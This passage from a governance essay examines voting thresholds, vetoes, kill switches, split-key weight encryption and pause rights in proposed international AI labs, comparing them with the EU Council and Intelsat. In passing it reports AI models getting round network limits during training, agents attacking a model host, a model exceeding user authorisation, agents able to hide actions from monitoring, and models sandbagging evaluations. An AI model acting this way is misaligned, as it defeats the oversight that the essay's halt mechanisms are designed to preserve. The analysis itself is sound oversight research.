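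The same rule could be hard on a small state with a genuine concern. Von Ondarza and Stürzer mention that the Baltic states fear being overruled on Russia policy, and Greece and Cyprus on Turkey policy. Any group large enough to block a qualified majority could also refuse to recognise a claim, so Germany and France would need only two partners to reject one from Estonia. If the claim passed, Estonia would have a full veto among the leaders. Extending majority voting requires the consent of the states most worried about losing their veto, so they would have to be willing to accept this exchange.

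## Who could stop what in proposals for a joint AI lab

The Baltic states, Greece and Cyprus know which EU decisions they may one day want to stop. Governments founding a joint AI lab would find this harder to predict, because they would have to divide up the powers to stop decisions before the lab had built anything.

In early October 2026, no group of governments was running a joint AI lab, and such labs existed only as proposals. *Who Can Say No?*, a paper from that month, describes control over the most advanced AI as spread across several countries, along a chain from models and computing hardware to applications and deployment, with no organisation in charge of the whole.

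Several proposals for a joint AI lab set a size limit above which all training must take place inside the lab. They measure size by the number of calculations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would take over at 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium at 10²⁴. Cass-Beggs and others set the limit by level of risk instead. Bilge would also ban every run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even inside the lab, without anyone having to object. To stop a particular run below that threshold, a government would need a vote, a veto or an off switch.

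### Votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the proposal that covers these powers in the most detail. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It bases the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The author expects many of the specifics to be wrong and does not currently plan to take the work further.

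The project's nine founders would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries on which the chip industry depends (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote.

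Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include deploying a model, choosing the values and limits that developers train into it, and releasing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it.

A major decision would need two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four could block it. The four chip countries could do this together, as could the four Five Eyes partners. If the eight allies held equal shares, four of them could block with 7.5% of the equity, whereas four states in the EU Council can block only if they represent more than 35% of the population. Only the United States could block alone, because no proposal can reach two thirds of the votes without it.

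How far the two-thirds vote would restrain the United States depends on who else has a vote. It is unclear from the note whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, and nobody can know in advance how much of the 23% would be sold to companies.

| Who votes | American share of the votes | Extra equity the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 77.6% | None |
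| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All of these | 52% | 14.7 points |

The United States could reach two thirds alone as long as countries held no more than 78% of all the equity. Each share bought by a company rather than a country would therefore help preserve American control. In the first two rows, only the founder condition gives the allies a say.

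But the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits that condition. It requires only two thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. If only founders voted, the United States could deploy a model, release its weights or rewrite the treaty without the consent of any other state. Even if all the equity carried votes, it could outvote its eight allies by winning 14.7 percentage points of the vote from other shareholders. The allies would hold 15%, less than half of what they would need to block a decision. The omission looks accidental, since the appendix is meant to spell out the same proposal, but governments that copied the treaty text would get a very different lab from the one the note proposes.

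### Training runs, kill switches and split keys

Neither the note's list of major decisions nor the longer list in the draft treaty includes pausing a training run, so by default a simple majority would decide whether a run starts, continues or stops. The largest shareholder would have 52% of the votes, so the others could not stop a run even if they all voted to.

The allies would have some influence before a run began. Choosing the company that develops the AI is a major decision under the draft treaty. The project would also follow a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits to safeguards as its models become more capable, and approving that policy would take two thirds of the votes. The policy could require the company to stop if tests gave certain results. However, enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so if the company ignored the policy with American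 support, the United States could apparently vote down any attempt to enforce it.

The same gap affects training outside the project. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's approval and under its oversight. Since this approval is not on the list of major decisions, the United States' votes alone would be enough to grant it to an American company.

*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) deliberately proposes giving the United States more control than other countries. It argues that most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This makes American participation more likely and keeps bureaucracy from slowing the project.

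The note relies on hardware to protect the allies against an American takeover. Data centres would be spread across several founder countries, with half in the United States, and would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". The switches are meant to guard against the United States seizing the data centres after the project has created AGI.

The wording does not specify whether one founder could act alone. If one founder could, New Zealand would be able to shut down every data centre, perhaps over a disagreement about a single training run. If several had to act together, the founders would still need to agree on how many. The draft treaty does not mention the switches.

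The author doubts that the United States would accept them. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests a milder arrangement, which the author credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A founder could clearly act alone, but only against its own chips. If the eight allies owned half of the chips in equal shares, each could destroy about 6%, which would slow a large training run but not end it. Destroying chips is also a poor way to pause, because nobody can restart them.

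Security creates another problem for the switches. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that a project run by the US government alone should cut its data centres off from outside networks to prevent theft. She points out that this rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the president would have to give the order to a designated person within the project. Forethought also wants very strong security, and a switch that works from Wellington or Tokyo would need a connection that attackers could try to exploit. The founders might have to station their own staff at each site instead.

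Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. It mentions Shamir's secret sharing as a possible method. In the simplest version, two people share a secret number. Someone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person a different point on the line, away from the axis. One point doesn't reveal the number, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine.

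If four founders withheld their points, the others would have only five and could not unlock the weights, even if the treaty gave the four no right to refuse. Six of the eight allies could unlock the weights without the United States, although the voting rule would never let them outvote it. The arrangement works best for stored weights. When a data centre trains or runs a model, the weights are normally unencrypted in the chips' memory, so whoever controls the building may not need the founders' points.

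The chip countries have another way to stop work that doesn't depend on the project's rules. Forethought lists threats that allies could make to bring the United States into the project, including refusing to supply advanced chips or the machines that make them. The chip countries could repeat that threat later, but withholding new equipment would not stop a run on chips already installed.

### How Intelsat's committee decided

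Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's early rules, which resembled Forethought's proposal in having a dominant American share and a higher threshold for important decisions. Under the interim agreements of 1964, an international committee governed the system and COMSAT, an American company, managed it. Votes were based on each country's expected use of the satellites. The United States began with 60.1%, and its share could not fall below 50.5%.

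On fourteen important subjects, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these subjects, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the committee had not agreed after 60 days, and the three non-European allies were then just enough. The Europeans, with about 31.4%, could delay a budget for two months by voting together, but they could not defeat it. The Ioannina mechanism similarly gives a minority time but not a veto.

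Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously but gives no count. Unanimity is as ambiguous here as in the Council. COMSAT may have avoided proposals that the Europeans would resist, or the Europeans may have agreed because they could not win.

The history offers some support for the last explanation. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realised their technology was not good enough and negotiated the best terms they could get. They also obtained a promise of new negotiations. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40%, took the management away from COMSAT after a transition, and made more room for regional systems. So some members of a committee that usually voted unanimously wanted a different distribution of power. But all sides had expected this outcome in 1964, so the new terms are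 not evidence that the Europeans resented particular decisions.

Forethought thinks US allies would have more bargaining power over AI than they had over Intelsat, because the United States depends on foreign companies for its most advanced chips. It adds that this could change once the United States has enough chips to develop AGI. Allies gained influence in Intelsat over time, but they might lose it in a joint lab.

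### Vetoes in a treaty to halt AI development

Some proposals give single states much more power to stop things because they aim to prevent development rather than share it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty to halt work towards it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². By their estimate, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

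An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It could take new initiatives only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who apply the rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that a monitored run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and that the technical body could pause the run over alarming findings.

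Each government could stop the other's larger permitted runs by refusing approval. The veto over the technical body instead keeps the current rule in force. If the United States wanted to raise the limit, China could refuse and the ban would stand. But if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous and the technical body wanted to lower the limit, either government could block that too. If the veto also covers pauses, a government could use it to keep its own run going.

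Scher and colleagues reduce the problem with an emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. A government that opposed a stricter limit would be bound by it for those 30 days, and could then restore the old limit by vetoing the change.

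### Chips that need permission to keep running

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how to build such rules into AI chips. A security processor on each chip would enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run. It would accept new rules only if all the "approvers", probably a few major states or blocs, had signed them cryptographically.

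Any approver could therefore veto a change. Aarne and Petrie see this as protection against abuse, since no group could use the rules against its rivals. But it also means the approver least worried about a risk decides whether the rules address it. They consider replacing unanimity with a supermajority and expect major states would still demand enough votes to block changes.

The rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, so that everyone had to install the latest version. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, every chip would lock. This turns a veto over new rules into a power to halt all work, unless some of the approvers can extend the old rules. Who holds that power then depends on how many signatures an extension needs. The table shows the choices for three approvers.

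| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can make the chips lock | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Any one approver | One state demands concessions from the others |
| Two | Any two approvers | Two states make demands of the third |
| One | Only all three together | A state agrees to stricter rules and secretly keeps using the old ones |

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the rules, so no single approver can block an extension. They worry especially about an approver that has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since it could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's. But under the heading "Embracing Veto Power" they also make a case for giving each major party a veto, as in the first row. Because AI research could endanger everyone, perhaps it should continue only while all the major parties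 consent. They think this is more feasible if it applies only to chips used for research, while other chips keep running existing models.

An earlier paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large runs as a speculative idea that only extreme scenarios might justify. It notes that the holder of a veto has to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may be commercially sensitive. Cryptographic proofs might let a developer confirm some facts about a run without revealing the rest.

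### Fewer votes to pause than to deploy

Forethought's rule makes deployment, but not training, harder to approve than other decisions. Four founders could keep a finished model from the public but could not stop the project from training it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model could be dangerous before its release, because thieves could steal it, its developers could misuse it, or, if it is capable enough, it might escape human control during training.

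An asymmetric threshold would close the gap by requiring fewer founders to pause a run than to approve deployment. If four of nine founders could pause a run, the group that can refuse deployment could also stop the training that leads to it. The run would continue only while at least six founders did not vote against it. A stricter rule would require six votes in favour at regular intervals, so abstentions would count against the run instead of helping it, as they would under the pause rule.

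*Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) sets out explicit thresholds for the governing bodies of research projects, rather than for a laboratory run by states. More than 33% of the votes could pause a project, and in safety-critical circumstances one person could. Stopping it would take more than 50%, and winding it down more than 66%. Among nine members with equal votes, that means three votes to pause, five to stop and six to wind down.

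Hastings-Woodhouse reaches a similar result for the American project without requiring a vote to pause. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run by asking a designated person to stop it. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff might have to justify the pause to the project's safety teams within an hour, and to its expert board and a senior government official a few hours later. The president could also order a halt alone.

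Starting again is harder in her design. At set checkpoints, such as before training, before the first internal use and before the model gets access to new systems, the developers would have to show the board that going on was safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree, so if nobody could make the case, work would stop without a vote to stop it. She compares the staff's power to pause work to the cord any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line. She acknowledges that an employee could use this power for sabotage, but expects the harm to be limited because longer pauses would need senior approval.

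States would need an equivalent of that senior approval, because a low threshold for pausing does not determine how long a pause lasts. If four of nine founders could pause a run and six votes were needed to resume it, those four could stop it permanently. If the pause ended after 30 days unless five founders renewed it, the four could only delay the run, much as the Europeans could delay Intelsat's budget.

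## Whether halt rights in a joint AI lab would work by anticipation

If four of nine founders could pause a training run, the company doing the training might plan its runs so that four founders never wanted to. The right would then go unused and still change the work, as a veto in the Council can. Nobody can check this directly, because no joint lab exists. The argument that it would happen has five premises:

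1. The developer can predict what would make founders halt a run.
2. Founders can see the work early enough to object.
3. The developer believes that founders would really call a halt, despite the cost to themselves.
4. Founders meet repeatedly and have other matters to trade, so they respect one another's objections and don't invent their own.
5. Founders who call a halt prefer the situation after it to letting the run continue.

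### How a lab compares with the Council

Officials in Brussels often work on the same subject for years and can tell from a draft what the law would do, so the Commission can often guess which clause a government would refuse. An AI developer can guess objections just as well for anything it chooses itself, such as the size of a run or whether the model may use the internet, but it cannot know before training everything the model will be able to do.

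It is hard to agree on a predictable trigger for a halt. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a common ceiling on capability until developers can monitor their models better. One of his measures is perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he says he doesn't know what they would be.

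Founders could announce that they would object to any run expected to score below 0.70, and the developer could plan its runs accordingly. But the developer could respect that limit and still produce the kind of model the founders feared, because further training can make a model more capable without changing its score from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

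Founders also need information early enough to act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. She would set the capability level for reporting well below the level for stopping work, to warn both sides that a halt was becoming likely. In her 2025 comparison of company policies, the factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If a joint lab's new model had 16 times the effective compute of its last one, the founders would receive four reports using OpenAI's factor, two using Anthropic's and one using Google DeepMind's.

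Without reports from the lab, its founders might learn very little. On 20 September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training got round the company's network limits. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt training to 25 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, puts the halt at 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A founder that relied on public statements would have learned of the restart 22 days late.

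The founders' own staff would see more if they worked inside the lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants American law to require companies to admit outside evaluators and give them employee-like access, and his AI company, Anthropic, has begun working with some. Small founders might lack enough specialists and would probably have to share inspectors. Insiders can miss things too. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

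Whether a threat to halt is believable depends partly on who pays for the halt. If idle chips and staff cost the lab $100 million a day, and members bear the cost in proportion to their equity, a 30-day halt in Forethought's proposed lab would cost the United States, with 52%, about $1.6 billion. Four allies that together hold 7.5% would pay $225 million. The low cost to the allies makes their threat believable, but it also makes the threat easy to misuse.

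If rivals outside the project are close behind, the money may matter less than the lost time. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. A founder that agrees with him would hesitate to call a long halt, and the developer would know it. Forethought would make the project's runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. It thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Under that plan, the founders' threat to halt becomes less believable as the project's lead shrinks.

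Anthropic's promise to pause is a warning that competition can weaken a commitment to halt. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which said that compliance might require breakthroughs in producing evidence that a model was safe. Anthropic said this implied a commitment to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than it could produce that evidence. By September 2025 the policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

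A developer in a joint lab could not cancel the founders' halt right that way, because it would be in a treaty. But the founders would face the same rivals and might decide never to use the right. Developers would then have no reason to anticipate a halt.

Ministers in the Council give way partly because they will need one another's help soon. Founders of a lab would take fewer decisions together, although they would also meet over trade, defence and chips. Suppose a founder can gain 5 by abusing its halt right today, and the others will make it lose 1 at each later meeting. With twenty meetings ahead, it would lose 20 and end up worse off. If the founders expect the lab to build AGI after three more meetings, and think nothing they do to one another will matter afterwards, it would expect to lose only 3 and so gain from the abuse. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its interim rules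 within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Founders would therefore have some reason to protect their reputations until the rules were replaced.

A halt also leaves a less stable default than a Council veto, after which the old law continues. Founders who halt a run keep the earlier models and avoid whatever they feared in the new one. But someone could still steal the half-trained model, and developers outside the lab would keep working. A founder that fears both an unsafe model and a foreign rival may prefer a halt for two weeks but dislike it after six months. A veto is weaker when its holder dislikes the default, so such a founder would have to accept weaker terms the longer the halt lasted.

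### Approving each stage or stopping a run

A lab can give founders a halt right in two ways. In an approval design, the developer needs their consent before each stage, so their inaction preserves the status quo, as a veto does in the Council. With a stop right, work continues until enough founders object.

With nine founders, requiring six to approve a decision gives the same result as letting four block it, provided everyone votes. If six are in favour, only three can be against. The results can differ when some founders don't vote because they are undecided, uninformed or late.

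The table follows an imaginary run through four checkpoints of the kind that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, with one vote for each founder.

| Checkpoint | The founders' views | Six must approve | Four can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Seven in favour, two undecided | Training starts | Training starts |
| After pretraining | Four in favour, three against, two undecided | Work waits | Work continues |
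| Before internal use | Five in favour, four against | Work waits | Work stops |
| Before wider access | Test results arrive late, and nobody has a view | Work waits | Work continues |

After pretraining, the two undecided founders can't tell whether the test results are alarming. Under the approval rule, the developer needs both of their votes. It might spend three weeks on further tests to convince them, and a developer that expected this would run those tests earlier. Under the stop rule, the three worried founders need to persuade one undecided founder, using information that mostly comes from the developer. The developer may benefit if the results are hard to read. An approval rule should therefore produce more anticipation, though this is an inference from the voting rules and no one has measured it.

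Requiring approval also gives bargaining power to founders who have no objection. If the two undecided founders take three weeks to decide, idle chips cost the lab $2.1 billion at the rate assumed above, so those founders could ask for something in return for deciding sooner. Under the stop rule they could offer the developer much less, because the run goes ahead without their approval. Frequent checkpoints might also wear founders down until they approved everything by habit, and their recorded consent would then mean little.

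A lab could require approval at a few important stages and let founders stop the run at any time between them. An approval rule alone gives founders no power between checkpoints, and OpenAI's model got around its network limits in the middle of training. A stop right covers every moment but works only if founders are watching and willing to use it.

The checkpoint before internal use matters even if the lab never plans to release the model. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models that were more capable than earlier ones and harder to control in internal tests. The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training even more advanced ones. Anthropic said keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk.

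### Dangers that nobody foresees

The main objection to relying on anticipation is that it affects only the choices people make on purpose. The Commission can leave out a clause it expects a government to veto, but a developer can't leave out a fault or ability it doesn't know about. No one at OpenAI proposed that a model exploit a mistake in the network settings, so founders could not have signalled in advance that they would refuse. Someone had to notice what had happened and stop the run.

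Tests at checkpoints would not remove this problem. Hastings-Woodhouse points to evidence that models can tell a test from real use, and says they may then deliberately underperform or hide their goals. She also thinks nobody can yet make a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If she is right, the founders of a joint lab should worry a little if it goes several years without a halt, whereas several years without a veto in the Council could simply mean that governments agreed.

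After its incidents, OpenAI built a "Control Room" that can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. It is part of the shared system that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own off switch.

Governments would need much longer to give the order. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even an hour is about a hundred times as long as OpenAI's 35 seconds, and four founders would still have to read the report, consult their experts and vote. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks no one has ruled out that an AI system could improve itself beyond human control within hours or even minutes, though the idea is speculative.

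Staff on site or an automatic limit would therefore have to halt a run first, and the founders would then decide whether the halt should last. This would suit the approval design, because the run would stay stopped until enough founders agreed to restart it.

Halt rights could still work by anticipation when a fault is unknown. A developer can't predict the fault, but it can predict that founders will ask how hard it looked for one, so it may test more thoroughly and keep better records. Before OpenAI restarted training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, and during the exercise the company also found one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI had publicly promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so it had reason to expect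 questions. But this happened after an incident, under a halt that OpenAI had imposed on itself, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do in advance to satisfy someone else.

Scrutiny can also make people less careful. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, consider a board that could veto or delay a model's release. They warn that other teams may rely on the board and assess risks less thoroughly themselves, particularly if the board can make only superficial checks. They think clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce this effect.

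A developer may also avoid a test because it fears the result. Under a stop right, a bad result can bring a halt but a missing result usually won't, so the developer can be better off not testing. Under an approval rule, a missing result also holds up the work. The reply is therefore more convincing for a lab that needs approval at each stage.

Anticipation of a halt would probably shape what a developer plans, such as the size of a run, the access it gives a model and the date of a release. It would likely do less about accidents during training, where the right would help only if someone used it.

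### When companies halted their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work during 2026 while they were competing closely with each other.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in August: OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen and test its research environments | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
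| September: OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A model in training got round its network limits | 11 days |
| September: OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised | Permanent, though a successor came out on 17 November |
| November: Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |

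Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI announced the first of these halts in August, but Condon dates it to July, after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Of these cases, the shelved release comes closest to anticipation, because OpenAI held the model back before any outsider blocked it. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It may have been anticipating the government's reaction or its customers' complaints,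 or it may have agreed with its researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

Anthropic's record is similarly mixed. Seven months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November the company postponed pretraining of its next model until January, and said it would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety. It was thus still willing to choose a particular delay after abandoning its general promise to pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi remarks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate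 its choice in ways that are not obvious.

In all of these cases, the owner decided when to stop, what to include and when to start again. None of the cases tests whether a majority would obey if a minority halted work that the majority wanted to continue. OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. When METR and Redwood Research reported separately on the weaknesses they had found, OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

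The cases show that companies can withstand a halt of two weeks, and perhaps of six, even with a rival close behind. A founder's threat of a short halt should therefore be believable, though it doesn't follow that a threat of an indefinite one would be.

Competition also seems to shorten the pauses that companies choose. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Pauses can also be partial. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If a treaty gave founders a right to "halt work" without defining the work, the developer could carry on with much of it.

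Several people have argued that owners should not hold this power alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei now wants legislation. One of his principles, listed in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes US congressman Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

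If the United States passed such a law, outsiders would for the first time hold a halt right over the leading developers. The developers' behavior under it would be much better evidence of how halt rights might work in a joint lab than their voluntary pauses are.

### Keeping a halt right from becoming a bargaining chip

Hungary used its veto to recover frozen funds, and founders could use a halt right in the same way. A halt does little harm to a small group of founders and a great deal to the lab. Requiring four founders to agree to a halt reduces the danger, because an unrelated demand would have to suit four governments. But the four chip countries in Forethought's plan might well agree on one, such as better terms for their chip companies. The United States, with half the data centres on its soil, could respond to repeated demands by leaving and taking its share of the computing power.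 These last two points are guesses about how governments would behave.

One safeguard is to require founders to give a reason from an agreed list. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose something similar for research institutions, which could veto military or abusive uses of their work. A group would decide on vetoes and could use them only for defined triggers, with appeals and protection from retaliation for objectors. In the paper's simple model, six people share responsibility and each does their part with probability 0.95. Only about 13% of the responsibility is enforceable without a veto, compared with 100% with one. But the model assumes the 100% figure, so it illustrates the argument without supporting it.

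A narrow list of permitted reasons for a halt helps a developer predict halts and makes it harder to halt a run on a pretext, but it excludes dangers that nobody foresaw. A lab could adopt a rule, so far untried, that allows a long halt for a listed reason and a halt of only a few days for any other. Founders with a new worry could then stop a run while they looked for evidence, and founders who wanted a concession would gain only a short delay.

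A deadline on halts weakens the threat of calling one. At $100 million a day, a halt that must end after 14 days can cost the lab at most $1.4 billion. Fourteen days would have been long enough for OpenAI's September halt, but not for Anthropic's delay. However, a developer can wait for the deadline without fixing anything, so four founders might be able to stop a run for two weeks, five to extend the halt to six weeks, and six to extend it further. Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for employees similarly requires more senior approval for longer pauses. The founders would also need a rule against calling a new halt for the same reason the day after the old one ended.

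Having other founders review the reasons for a halt would expose weak ones, but a majority could also use the review to dismiss a small state's genuine concern. Technical specialists may judge more fairly than governments. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a process at the American nuclear regulator that lets an employee dispute a safety decision before a panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous and can appeal. A joint lab could draw its panel from founders that had neither called the halt nor hosted the run, and keep the run stopped during the review.

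The panel's decision would have to bind the developer. Schuett and colleagues describe how Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Sahoo and colleagues admit that hostile actors could capture a body with veto power, and a panel that depended on one dominant member for money or data would face the same risk.

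Rehearsals have the fewest drawbacks. The State Department regularly practises with CRITIC and aims to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. Founders could do the same, and could also stop and restart a small training run. Hastings-Woodhouse says that pausing a single run is technically simple and that getting permission would take longer, so rehearsals should focus on getting permission. They would also make a threat to halt more believable, because the developer would have seen the founders stop a run. Some rehearsals should be unannounced, because announced ones would test only how the lab behaves when it is ready.

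A log of threats would help most in showing whether unused halt rights had changed the developer's plans. Researchers have struggled to answer the equivalent question about vetoes in the Council. The founders would record the date of each objection and the developer's plans before and after it. Readers could then distinguish objections that changed a run, objections that the developer ignored, and runs that nobody opposed. Recording threats could drive them into private conversations, much as some Council decisions moved to the lunch break when sessions were public. The founders could seal the log for several years to reduce that risk.

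Even a complete log of threats would miss changes a developer made before anyone objected. To catch those, the developer would have to record the plans it dropped and why. If it cut a planned run to a third of its size, it would record whether the cause was money, a technical problem or an objection it expected from four founders. Developers might name the founders to look cooperative, so a reader would want to check the entry against the lab's budget for the same month.
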